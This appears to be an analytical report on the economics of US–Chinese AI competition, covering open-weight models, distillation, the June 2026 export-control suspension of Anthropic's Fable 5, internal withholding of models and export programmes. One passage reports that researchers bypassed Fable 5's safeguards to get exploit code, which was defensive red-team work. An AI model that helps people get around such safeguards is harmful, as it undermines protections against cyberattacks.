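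Something similar happened with open-source software in the 1990s. Established companies feared that free programs would wipe out their profits, but most customers still wanted someone to install, connect and support their systems. Some opponents of free software later made money from it, including Microsoft, which was once hostile to the free operating system Linux but later offered it on its cloud service. Taboga acknowledges that the comparison has limits. Companies pay large sums to train open-weight models, whereas volunteers wrote much of the early free software, and some software sellers did lose heavily when a free product replaced their main one.

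### American developers' sales

Anthropic has published the most detailed accounts of any leading American developer, and they show no damage from Chinese competition up to the middle of 2026. According to Parekh, its revenue rose from $386 million in 2024 to $4.6 billion in 2025, then to $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 alone. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million that quarter, its only operating profit in the six quarters for which it gave figures. Its sales more than doubled between the first and second quarters, while American companies on OpenRouter were moving to Chinese models. OpenAI's accounts are not yet public, and it is not expected to sell shares until 2027.

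Anthropic's revenue growth then slowed to 45% in the third quarter, when revenue reached $16.8 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The slowdown coincided with K3's release, but Mowshowitz attributes it to customers' dislike of several new versions of Claude, OpenAI's impressive GPT-6 Astra and a possible summer dip in demand. At 45% a quarter, revenue would still more than quadruple in a year.

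If K3 had forced Anthropic to cut its prices, Anthropic's profit margin should have fallen. Its adjusted operating margin was about 10% in the first half of the year and 11% in the third quarter. But falling computing costs could have offset the effect of lower prices, and many customers had signed contracts before K3 existed. Nobody can observe what Anthropic would have sold without Chinese competitors.

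Some customers had already begun to complain about cost. *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) relays an AI consultant's account to Axios of a client that accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month. Matt Rogers, who runs the American company Mill, called the risk of businesses moving to cheaper models "existential and, frankly, escalating". According to Sacra, OpenRouter's customers increasingly use cheap open models for easy tasks and reserve expensive ones for hard work. American developers can withstand this shift as long as they gain hard, well-paid work faster than they lose easy work.

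Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October, before selling shares to the public. According to the summary in *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic warns investors that outsiders have tried to distil, extract or reverse-engineer its models, and that if they succeed, its products could become less distinctive and competitors could launch cheaper ones. It also warns that strict regulation in the West could help companies in less regulated countries innovate and grow faster.

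These warnings include most of the arguments against openness, but they are not forecasts. Companies list every serious risk they can think of in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and Anthropic's list runs to 94 pages. Mowshowitz points to another passage, where Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI, which would make staying ahead more important than keeping its current models secret.

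Amodei was milder about open models in the July statement Anthropic published. He agreed that they strengthen competition for at least some uses and give customers more control, and he wanted targeted legal and commercial measures against distillation. He has an obvious interest in appearing relaxed about competitors shortly before a share sale, while the company's lawyers have an interest in sounding worried.

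### How Chinese developers earn money from free models

Moonshot's sales are tiny compared with Anthropic's. *China's Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026) reports that its annual recurring revenue (roughly a month's continuing sales multiplied by 12) rose from $200 million in April to $300 million in June. Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was equivalent to $46 billion a year, about 150 times Moonshot's June figure. Moonshot's June figure comes to $25 million a month before costs, an eighth of the monthly profit assumed for a single frontier model in the earlier return formula.

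Most of that money presumably comes from subscriptions to Moonshot's Kimi service and from API access. Publishing the weights lets other companies undercut Moonshot, but Moonshot can sell each model before the weights come out, and its engineers know best how to run it. Many customers would also rather pay the original developer than assess a dozen hosting companies.

In July Moonshot could not serve everyone who wanted to pay. CFi.CN's *Moonshot因Kimi火爆暂停订阅 300亿估值冲刺香港IPO* (2026) reports that requests far exceeded expectations in the 48 hours after K3's launch. The company stopped accepting new subscribers, gave priority to existing ones and intended to reopen subscriptions in stages, with separate plans for programmers and other users. A developer short of chips loses less by publishing a model, because it would have had to turn away some of the customers who go to other hosts.

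Moonshot would lose even less if the companies hosting its models paid it. By September it was discussing revenue-sharing agreements under which Microsoft, Amazon and Google would host Kimi, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026). If a cloud company sold K3 at Moonshot's own price of $15 per million output tokens and gave Moonshot a fifth of the revenue, Moonshot would collect $3 per million tokens without using its own chips. The American company would keep the other $12 and pay for the computing out of that.

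The cloud companies might prefer to download the weights and pay nothing, so the licence terms matter. The House Committee on Homeland Security and its partner committee report that new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. This lets start-ups and researchers use a model for free while the developer charges the few companies that can afford to pay.

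Alibaba has a different reason to give models away. It owns a large cloud business, and people who adopt Qwen need computers to run it. Alibaba earns hosting fees only if they choose its cloud, though. Airbnb runs Qwen on American servers, so those fees go to another company. Alibaba and Tencent can also use their models to improve other products and wait for the benefits, whereas Z.ai and MiniMax have much less to fall back on.

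Moonshot currently gets far more money from investors than from customers. It raised over $2 billion in May, nearly seven times its annual recurring revenue. *Moonshot plans to list in Hong Kong within six months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported a valuation of more than $30 billion in July, and China Money Network put it at $50 billion by September, about 170 times Moonshot's annual recurring revenue as of June. In October, investors were discussing a valuation of $1.5–1.7 trillion for Anthropic, at most about 25 times its annualized sales. Moonshot's investors evidently expect it to earn much more in future, and its decision to publish its models has not deterred them.

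Some of the support comes from the state. The House committees say leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses and rely on state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. China Mobile, a state-owned telephone company, took part in Moonshot's May fundraising. Local governments also issue vouchers that reduce what eligible companies pay for computing power and data.

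Taboga warns against treating every low Chinese price as a subsidy, because efficient engineering and ordinary commercial strategy can also lower prices, and outsiders can't easily tell the three apart. Losses alone are weak evidence of a subsidy. Anthropic also lost money for years, and it has raised $141 billion from investors, about 25 times as much as Moonshot. The important difference for American developers is how long the funding will last, because private investors eventually want a profit, while a government that values influence abroad may keep paying for cheap models indefinitely.

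### Signs that Chinese developers may publish less

A developer that is well behind gives up little revenue by publishing its models, because few customers would pay much for them, and it gains users and a reputation. It gives up more as its models approach the frontier. Chinese developers are now close enough for some to reconsider publishing. In mid-November 2026 Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without releasing the weights and presented it as a rival to the best American models, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*. Alibaba had kept some of its strongest models closed before, so this is not a complete change of policy, and it could still publish the weights later. Moonshot, by contrast, published K3.1 Pro within two weeks of unveiling it.

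The House committees believe that China's developers are moving from winning users to charging them, and they cite the new licences as evidence. K3's higher price fits that account, but it could also reflect the cost of running such an enormous model and Moonshot's shortage of chips.

The Chinese government could also close the models itself. Officials have reportedly discussed limits on foreign access that could cover models not yet released, though Sequoia notes that they had not announced a final policy. Such limits would conflict with the State Council's call for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", because Chinese models would lose much of that influence if foreigners couldn't use the best ones. Under a ban, Moonshot would also lose its prospective deals with American cloud companies just as it was trying to sell shares in Hong Kong.

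American developers would gain from such a ban, since their customers would no longer get a cheap new substitute every few months. American companies that build on Chinese models would lose, some much sooner than others. Airbnb might keep using an old version of Qwen for years to summarise support calls, but a company that sells programming tools would need a better model within months. It would have to train one, buy from an American developer or make do with the best open-weight model available elsewhere.

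## What happens when American models are withheld from customers

The US government took Anthropic's newest model away from all paying customers for nearly three weeks in June 2026, whereas a Chinese ban on foreign access is still only a possibility. American developers have also held models back by choice, and by November employees at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to stop releasing their best ones.

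### The June 2026 suspension

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, blocks many requests related to hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing weaknesses in software.

The Commerce Department's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order required Anthropic to obtain a licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. The company had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8,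 remained available.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the rest of the dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department imposes the controls, and Anthropic disables both models |
| 26 June | The government approves access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls on both models |
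| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide on Anthropic's own services |

The controls lasted 18 days, and customers waited about a day longer for Fable 5. Anthropic gave partners the earlier Mythos Preview in April, although the law firm HSF Kramer dates Mythos 5 to that month.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic said this was routine defensive work and that every other model it tested, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could write the same code. If that is right, the order denied Anthropic's customers a capability they could still get from a Chinese company. However, Anthropic was defending its own product, and David Sacks said the company had "refused to fix" the problem, according to FutureSearch's *How the Claude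 Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026).

Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that the department dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. These included giving government testers early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security.

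Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The department relied partly on a rule about military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, yet it required a licence for foreigners everywhere. Anthropic already refused to sell to Chinese companies, so nearly all the legitimate foreign customers who lost access were in other countries.

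### Looking for an effect on sales

Nobody has published a separate figure for what the suspension cost Anthropic or what Chinese developers gained from it. *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), a Reuters report in Business Standard on a draft of Anthropic's share prospectus, says the company listed the June controls among its risks and warned of "significant reputational harm". The company's warning about "material revenue losses" concerned events in February, when the president ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and the Defense Department declared the company a supply-chain risk.

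Anthropic's sales more than doubled in the quarter that included the suspension. They might have grown even faster without it, but the accounts cannot show that. Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic's $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed* points out that customers had used Fable 5 for only three days, too short a time for many to depend on it. Growth slowed in the following quarter, when Fable 5 was back on sale. Mowshowitz lists trouble over data retention among the likely causes, but not the suspension. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse, and acknowledges that this policy hurts it with customers. The conditions on using Fable 5 may have reduced Anthropic's sales more than the 18-day suspension did.

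FutureSearch, a forecasting company, compared its predictions from before and after the order. Its central estimate of Anthropic's annualised sales in May 2027 stayed at $93 billion, but its estimate of the chance that Anthropic would sell shares to the public by 21 May 2027 fell from about 88% to 78%. Its low-end estimate of Anthropic's market value fell from $750 billion to $627 billion, then recovered to about $720 billion after the government lifted the controls. Anthropic priced its shares on 18 November, four weeks earlier than FutureSearch's central forecast. These are only one forecaster's expectations, but like the accounts, they show no large loss.

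KrASIA's *Chinese AI usage by US firms soared after Mythos restrictions*, a Nikkei Asia article, reports that American companies' use of Chinese AI services surged in June. The article's own example suggests that cost was the cause, although the title implies that the restrictions were. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase moved much of its work to Chinese models because its AI bills were soaring.

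The timing also makes the suspension a doubtful explanation. Fortune (2026) reported on 16 June that the four most-used models on OpenRouter the previous week all came from Chinese companies. The order arrived on the Friday evening of that week, too late to have caused this. By early July Chinese models had 46.4% of OpenRouter's traffic and American ones 35.7%, according to Forkast, which says that businesses were routing around American restrictions. But the Chinese share had been at least 30% since February, and Moonshot and Z.ai both released new models within a day of the order. Fable 5's customers were also unlikely to switch to the cheapest Chinese models. They had chosen to pay $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of Opus 4.8, and could still use Opus or GPT-5.5.

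OpenRouter could test the claim with its own records by comparing customers who tried Fable 5 between 9 and 12 June with similar customers who used only other Claude models. If the first group moved more of its work to Chinese models in the following weeks, the suspension would probably be the reason.

The best-documented complaint comes from Legion, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, which sued the government to overturn the order. According to HSF Kramer, Legion alleged that losing the models had significantly affected its business.

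### Lost income

The formula for the return on a training run gives a rough idea of what such a delay costs. In the base example, the developer earns $200 million a month during a six-month lead, then $60 million a month until the model becomes obsolete 18 months after its planned release. An 18-day delay is 0.6 of a month, and its cost depends on what rivals do in the meantime.

If rivals advance independently, their cheap substitute arrives on the same date as before. The developer loses 0.6 months of its lead:

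*0.6 × $200 million = $120 million*

If rivals can begin to catch up only once the model is out, the substitute also arrives 18 days late. The developer keeps its full six-month lead and loses time only from the less profitable period afterwards:

*0.6 × $60 million = $36 million*

Reality probably lies between the two. If a fraction *c* of the delay passes on to rivals, a delay of *d* months costs

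*πd[1 − c(1 − s)]*

where *π* and *s* are again the monthly profit during the lead and the share of it kept afterwards. With *c* at one half, the 18 days cost $78 million. Longer delays cost proportionally more:

| Delay | Rivals advance independently | Rivals start only at release |
|---|---|---|
| 18 days | $120 million | $36 million |
| 60 days | $400 million | $120 million |
| 90 days | $600 million | $180 million |
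| 6 months | $1.2 billion | $360 million |

The model in the example earns $420 million more than it cost to develop. A delay of just over two months would wipe out that gain if rivals could advance without the model's release. If they had to wait for the release, the developer could delay for seven months before making a loss.

Many people in this debate hold views that are hard to reconcile with these figures. Anyone who believes that Chinese progress rests mainly on distilling American models should expect delays to cost American developers fairly little, because a delay holds Chinese developers back too. Delays cost the most if Chinese developers can progress without answers from American models, but then there is less reason to withhold those answers.

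The calculation treats the suspension as a late release and leaves out what customers bought instead. If Anthropic recovered half the lost profit through extra sales of Opus 4.8, the loss falls to $60 million or $18 million. Even $120 million is only about 1% of Anthropic's $11.6 billion revenue for that quarter, so the loss could easily have gone unnoticed.

Fear of further orders could cost more. David Linthicum, a cloud-computing analyst, told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might now hesitate to release its next model, since a similar order could cost it billions in revenue. A developer that expects to lose part of its lead on every model has less reason to pay to train the next one.

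### Lost users and feedback

A customer who changes supplier during a suspension may not come back. Linthicum expected foreign customers to drift towards models from their own countries, and Neil Shah, another analyst, called the order "a great move for China" in Fortune. Both made their predictions within days of the order.

Companies do not have to lose a model to start planning for its loss. Suppose that a company would lose $100,000 for each day without its main model, and expects one 19-day suspension every five years. Its average loss is

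*19 × $100,000 ÷ 5 = $380,000 a year*

Keeping a tested replacement ready is worthwhile if it costs less than that. HSF Kramer advises businesses to review their contracts and contingency plans for this reason. The replacement need not be Chinese. When the government suspends one company's model, customers can switch to another American model, and in June they could even use an older one from the same company. Downloaded weights become much more attractive if customers expect an order covering every American developer, because no government can switch off a copy that runs on the customer's own computers.

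Withholding a model also deprives its developer of information about how people use it, including failures that the developer's tests missed. Anthropic lost less than three weeks of this information for Fable 5. A Chinese developer gains such information only if the customer switches to that developer's API rather than running a downloaded copy of the model.

### Limited releases and the supply of answers

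Developers sometimes choose to sell a model to only a few customers. eWeek's *US Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Fable 5 Worldwide* reports that Anthropic held Mythos back from the public because of its hacking ability and released it to selected partners. According to HSF Kramer, the original partners were a few dozen security vendors and large technology companies, along with the US government.

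OpenAI also limited access to GPT-5.6 at first, though less voluntarily. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released the new models only to a small group of partners whose participation it had shared with officials. It called this a "short-term step" towards wider release in the coming weeks. According to Forkast, about 20 organisations had access to GPT-5.6 Sol. Independent testers had ranked Sol and listed its price by late July, so the restricted stage seems to have lasted only weeks.

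An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary scheme in which the government could review advanced models for up to 30 days before release. HSF Kramer questions how voluntary the scheme is, because the government imposed controls on Anthropic ten days later, even though the company had given the government a preview of the model. OpenAI made its decision while Fable 5 was still switched off.

A limited release earns less, but it also gives rivals fewer answers to train on. Limiting the release of Mythos 5 does not seem to have kept its abilities from China for long, since Moonshot's K3.1 Pro, unveiled about four and a half months later, matched it in hacking tests. If Moonshot learned from other American models instead, limiting one company's model can do little while competitors sell models that are nearly as good.

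Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 15 July, 36 days after Fable 5's release. The suspension roughly halved the time Moonshot had to collect Fable's answers before the launch, leaving about 17 days, three in June and 14 in July. K3 still ranked just behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Either Moonshot collected what it needed in that time, or Fable's answers contributed little to K3.

Cutting off every customer is an expensive way to stop a few distillers. FutureSearch mentions a Semafor report that officials suspected Chinese developers of distilling the model, which may have contributed to the order. If so, blocking the suspicious accounts would have addressed that concern while preserving Anthropic's revenue from other customers, provided that Anthropic could tell the distillers from everyone else.

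### Keeping the best models inside the company

By November the debate was about withholding models indefinitely. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and had struggled to make them safe enough to release. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Some wanted to reserve future frontier models for the companies' own use, and others wanted to stop training new ones. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even when doing so was costly.

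In the base example, a developer that never puts its model on sale gives up $1.92 billion of profit from customers and still has to pay the $1.5 billion the model cost. Withholding the model makes financial sense only if internal use is worth at least $1.92 billion, which it could be if the model can help build its successor. Mills also describes a middle course, in which companies keep the model private and sell products based on it for business, science and mathematics. Customers would then buy finished results, and rivals would see much less of how the model reached them.

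The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects developers to move towards keeping their models secret. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026), he argues that releasing a model slows research because it takes a great deal of work, such as building safeguards, preparing the model for cloud companies and training it to make slide presentations. The leading developer may decide it will earn more by reaching superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) first than by selling today's models.

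*Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) quotes a passage from Patel that cites an investment fund's leaked letter. The letter puts Anthropic's own share of Claude use at about a third, whereas between January and June it had been under a tenth. By the letter's estimate, training, experiments and this internal use together take up over 70% of the company's compute. If so, closing to all customers would free at most 30% of the compute and increase the amount for internal work by up to 43% (30 ÷ 70), but it would also end the sales that help pay for the compute.

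Internal use can make the real gap with China grow while the public gap shrinks. Suppose that an American developer has just released a model six months ahead of its Chinese rival. For the next six months it releases nothing, but it uses its newer models to do research one and a half times as fast as before. The Chinese company continues at the ordinary pace. Measured in months of ordinary progress, with the Chinese company starting at zero, the result is:

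| | At the start | Six months later |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese model | 0 | 6 |
| Best American model on sale | 6 | 6 |
| Best American model inside the company | 6 | 15 |
| Gap the public can measure | 6 | 0 |
| Real gap | 6 | 9 |

Customers would conclude that China had caught up, and the American developer could no longer charge more for its best public model, even though its technological lead would have grown by half. If the Chinese company had relied on new answers from American models for half its progress, it would have advanced by only three months. The American developer's lead would then appear to be three months but would actually be 12.

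The speed-up in this example is invented, and the result depends on it. If internal models did not speed up research, the real gap would stay at six months. It could shrink if lost sales forced the developer to buy less compute. Outsiders would find it hard to tell which was happening.

### Amodei's waiting period and Patel's amendment

Two proposals would limit how far a developer can get ahead in private. Both concern recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which help build still better ones.

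Amodei proposed his rule in November. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) contains the full passage. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve future frontier models. An agency could make the period much longer. The company could still sell the model during the wait, so it need not lose any income. The rule might encourage earlier releases, since a company that cannot yet use a model for research has more reason to sell it.

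Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly inadequate. Parekh reports that the company is also delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, and that its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. Investors did not appear to think a short delay would ruin the return on the next model, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

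China is Amodei's main reason for slowing down rather than stopping. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. In his earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argued that developers could slow down together without giving up their commercial advantage or the American lead. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises Amodei's answer to people who fear that China would catch up, which is that America has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Anthropic has argued separately that stopping distillation and the evasion of export controls might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

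Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a model of AI progress to estimate how much a required waiting period for new models would delay superintelligence. They found a delay of 126 days for a 60-day wait and 37 days for a 14-day wait. The effect is limited because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. But if Chinese developers started seven months behind, the average gap Epoch AI measured up to 2025, and advanced independently, a 126-day delay would leave them only about three months behind.

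This subtraction is rough because it combines a forecast about future models with a measurement of past ones. It also assumes that Chinese progress would continue unchanged. tilmanr and Schaeffer argue that what matters is how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down, which today's lag doesn't show. The more Chinese developers depend on distilling new American models, the more an American slowdown would slow them too. Lifland doubts that the lead is long enough either way, because he thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower progress, and therefore probably an agreement with China.

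Patel supports the waiting period but wants companies to make the model public during it, so that no company could use a model to build its successor until the public had been able to use it for at least 90 days. He argues that if a company does not trust its safeguards enough to let the public use a model, it should not trust the model to build a more powerful one. AdamYedidia mostly agrees but is less convinced that a trouble-free public release would show that a model was safe to use for building its successor.

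The amendment would let developers earn money and learn from users while they waited. It would also give foreign rivals access to the model before its own developer could use it for research. Patel responds that public models could refuse to do frontier machine-learning research, to keep "our adversaries" from using them to speed up their own self-improvement while American companies waited.

Refusals would not stop distillation, though. A model that refuses to design a new training method will still fix programs and solve mathematics problems, and a rival can train on those answers. Ninety days is plenty of time to collect them, given how quickly MiniMax once switched to a new Claude model. Patel's rule would work better alongside strong defences against distillation. Without them, a Chinese developer could train on the new model's answers and use the resulting model for its own research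 before the American company's 90 days were up.

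## How exporting American models affects the money spent on training them

Foreign customers help pay for American training runs, but each new market also gives rivals more ways to get at a model. How much rivals can take depends on what is exported.

### What crosses the border

People use "openness" for three policies that have little in common financially:

| Policy | Who pays the developer | What can leak | Who can cut off access |
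|---|---|---|---|
| Selling API access abroad | Foreign customers, for each token | The model's answers | The developer or the US government |
| Placing closed weights in a foreign data centre | Foreign customers, for each token | The answers, and the weights if someone steals them | The developer, the US government or the host country |
| Giving the weights away | Nobody, unless the developer sells something else or receives a subsidy | Everything in the weights, at once | Nobody |

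A developer can serve a bank in Jakarta from a data centre in Virginia, so that only the model's answers leave the United States. The developer may still want a copy of the model in Indonesia, because nearby computers respond faster and some customers must keep their data in the country. The bank gets the same answers either way, but a thief who broke into the Indonesian site could take the whole model, and the developer could not then cut off the thief's access by closing an account.

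The US government can also stop foreign sales, as it did with the June 2026 directive. Some foreign buyers will pay less for a service that Washington can cut off.

### The diffusion rule

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department announced what became known as the diffusion rule. It mainly controlled chips, but also the weights of the strongest closed models. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), exporters would need a licence to send many countries the weights of a closed model trained with 10²⁶ or more arithmetic operations.

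Under the rule, as the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) explains, companies based in the United States and 18 close partners, including Japan, Taiwan and Britain, could have held controlled weights without a licence in most of the world if they met security standards for storing them. Officials would normally have refused applications to send weights to anyone else. An American cloud company could therefore have run a frontier model in India, while an Indian company could not have held a copy. The Indian company could still have bought the model's answers, because the licence covered the weights rather than their use.

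The rule exempted open weights, because nobody can control a file that anyone can download. An American developer that could not get a licence to send its weights to one Indian company could therefore lawfully publish them for everyone, including Moonshot and DeepSeek. For the same reason, the rule also exempted closed models weaker than the best open-weight model. Every strong open-weight release from China would thus have freed some closed American models from control.

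The rule's computation threshold was a poor guide to which models needed protecting. It was about double the computation used to train the most advanced models of the time, according to Perkins Coie. By Epoch AI's speculative estimates, GPT-5 later fell below the threshold and Grok 4 well above it. Grok 4 scored slightly lower than GPT-5, so the rule would have controlled only the weaker of the two models.

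The limits on chips could have reduced American developers' foreign sales more than the control on weights. An American company with blanket approval to build data centres abroad would have had to keep at least half of its controlled chips in the United States, and could have put no more than 7% in any one country outside the group of close partners.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) confirms that the government never enforced the diffusion rule. Nobody therefore found out how much the rule would have cost or protected. The Trump administration announced in May 2025, the month companies were due to start complying, that it was rescinding the rule. It formally did so only in November 2026, in the regulation that also restricts Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres.

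The November regulation still favours American companies that operate abroad. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, but not if the recipient has its headquarters in the United States and the companies meet reporting requirements. A Brazilian bank may find it easier to rent computing power from an American cloud company than to equip its own data centre, which helps American developers sell their models' answers in Brazil.

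### The American AI Exports Program

The Trump administration's main policy for selling American AI abroad is the American AI Exports Program, which the president ordered in July 2025. The program opened to companies on 16 March 2026 with a call for proposals, according to the International Trade Administration's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026).

The programme left the chip controls and the licensing system in place, but its timing suggested a change of emphasis. Three days earlier, officials had withdrawn a draft rule that would have tied approval of chip exports to the size of the purchase. For the largest projects, the rule would also have required security assurances from the host government and investment in American AI. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) interprets the two events as a move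 by Washington from broad restrictions towards using a selected group of suppliers to influence AI infrastructure abroad. The paper comes from a Chinese university, but buyers in other countries may share its concern that a data centre could become an American "enclave" on foreign soil.

The call invited groups of companies to offer a "full-stack" package, which had to cover five things:

- chips, servers, cloud services and other infrastructure
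- systems for preparing and labelling data
- AI models
- security
- applications for particular kinds of work

The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) requires an American company to lead each consortium. Americans must own and control at least 51% of the company that owns a closed model. An open-weight model can come from any foreign developer except a Chinese one, provided a qualifying American company adapts, secures and supports it. An American company could therefore export a package built around a French open-weight model. Officials would count the package as American AI, but its sales might bring in no money to cover the cost of training an American model.

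A chosen package may get introductions to foreign governments, faster review of export licences and referrals to federal lenders. According to the call, selection does not guarantee a licence, financing or a buyer.

The International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026) reported that companies had submitted 78 applications by the 30 June deadline. That was three times what the Commerce Department had expected, according to David Fogel, a department official quoted in IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). Officials also warned that they had too few staff to promote American exports.

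On 16 November the department named the first 33 packages. By then it had renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program, with SI standing for "Super Intelligence". *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) describes one from the software company Salesforce, which uses its own models alongside other companies'. From 30 November, companies could also apply for help with a single foreign deal without covering all five parts. These numbers measure interest and approvals, not sales.

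The largest deal the U.S. Department of Commerce has announced so far is for tens of billions of dollars' worth of advanced chips, not models (*Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026). That money goes to chip companies. Anthropic or OpenAI will benefit only if people in Qatar use the chips to run their models, and the chips can also run Chinese models such as Kimi.

Critics have asked whether the programme will produce any sales that would not have happened anyway. *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) urges the government to use it for economic statecraft rather than to approve deals that companies would pursue without it. The American think tank CNAS (2025) had recommended spending public money only on strategically important exports that the private market would not deliver. It wanted officials to concentrate on "swing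 markets", where companies may invest too little relative to a country's strategic importance. The call for proposals partly follows this advice by favouring markets where American help could decide the choice between American and Chinese technology.

### Market size against lead time

Foreign sales spread the one-off cost of training over more customers. If ten million customers share the cost of a $1.5 billion training run, each has to pay $150 towards it. If exports bring in another 2.5 million customers, that share falls to $120, and the developer can cut its prices or spend more on the next model.

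The chip industry has made this argument for years. RealClearWorld's *The Limits of U.S. Export Controls on China* (2025), an opinion article, argues that in industries with heavy investment costs, smaller markets quickly lead to less research. Its main figure is Nvidia's estimate that it would initially lose about $400 million in revenue from chip controls, which measures lost sales rather than cuts to research. An article in Lawfare argues that controls now cost American technology companies billions of dollars in sales, and that policy swings between strict and lax because politicians are reluctant to hurt those companies too badly.

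Exports may also keep customers away from Chinese suppliers. The America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* predicts that American standards will spread along with the technology. How much income Chinese developers lose depends on what the customers would have done otherwise. Moonshot loses income if a customer would have paid for its API, but Alibaba loses none if the customer would have downloaded Qwen and run it on its own computers.

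One objection to exports is that every new market creates more ways to copy the models. Selling in more countries means more resellers, more subsidiaries whose owners are hard to trace and more accounts to monitor. The America First Policy Institute favours exports but warns that chips and cloud computing could reach adversaries unless the government sets strict and consistent security rules.

The formula for the return on a training run can put both effects on the same scale. Suppose that exports raise the monthly profit by a fraction *g* but shorten the lead. They pay for themselves as long as the lead shrinks by less than

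*x = [g / (1 + g)] × [L + sH / (1 − s)]*

months. As before, *L* is the lead without exports, *H* is the model's commercial life and *s* is the share of profit that the developer keeps once a cheap substitute exists. In the base example, *L* is 6, *H* is 18 and *s* is 0.3, so the second bracket comes to 13.7 months. If exports raise profit by 25%, the first bracket is 0.2 and *x* is about 2.7 months. Other assumptions give very different limits:

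| Rise in profit from exports | Keeps 10% after the lead | Keeps 30% | Keeps 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.7 months | 1.2 months | 3 months |
| 25% | 1.6 months | 2.7 months | The whole 6-month lead |
| 50% | 2.7 months | 4.6 months | The whole 6-month lead |

A developer with loyal customers should therefore care more about the size of its market, while one that mostly sells its newest model should care more about its lead over competitors.

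If exports did not shorten the lead, a 25% rise in profit would add $480 million over the model's life, about a third of the cost of the training run. Losing one month of the lead would reduce the gain to $305 million. These sums count only sales that would not have happened otherwise. If half of the export deals would have gone ahead without government help, the programme itself raises profit by only 12.5%, enough to offset the loss of at most a month and a half of the lead.

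Selling answers in one more group of countries seems unlikely to help Chinese developers catch up anything like 2.7 months sooner. Chinese distillers already reach American models through false accounts and resellers, and losing those routes altogether would set DeepSeek back three to six months, according to the unsourced estimate reported in November. To cancel a 25% rise in profit, the new markets alone would have to provide between 45% and 90% of the help that distillers get from all those routes. They might do so if American developers had closed every other route. Those routes are still open, so a distiller who can already buy access through a reseller gains little when American developers also sell to honest customers in a country such as Brazil.

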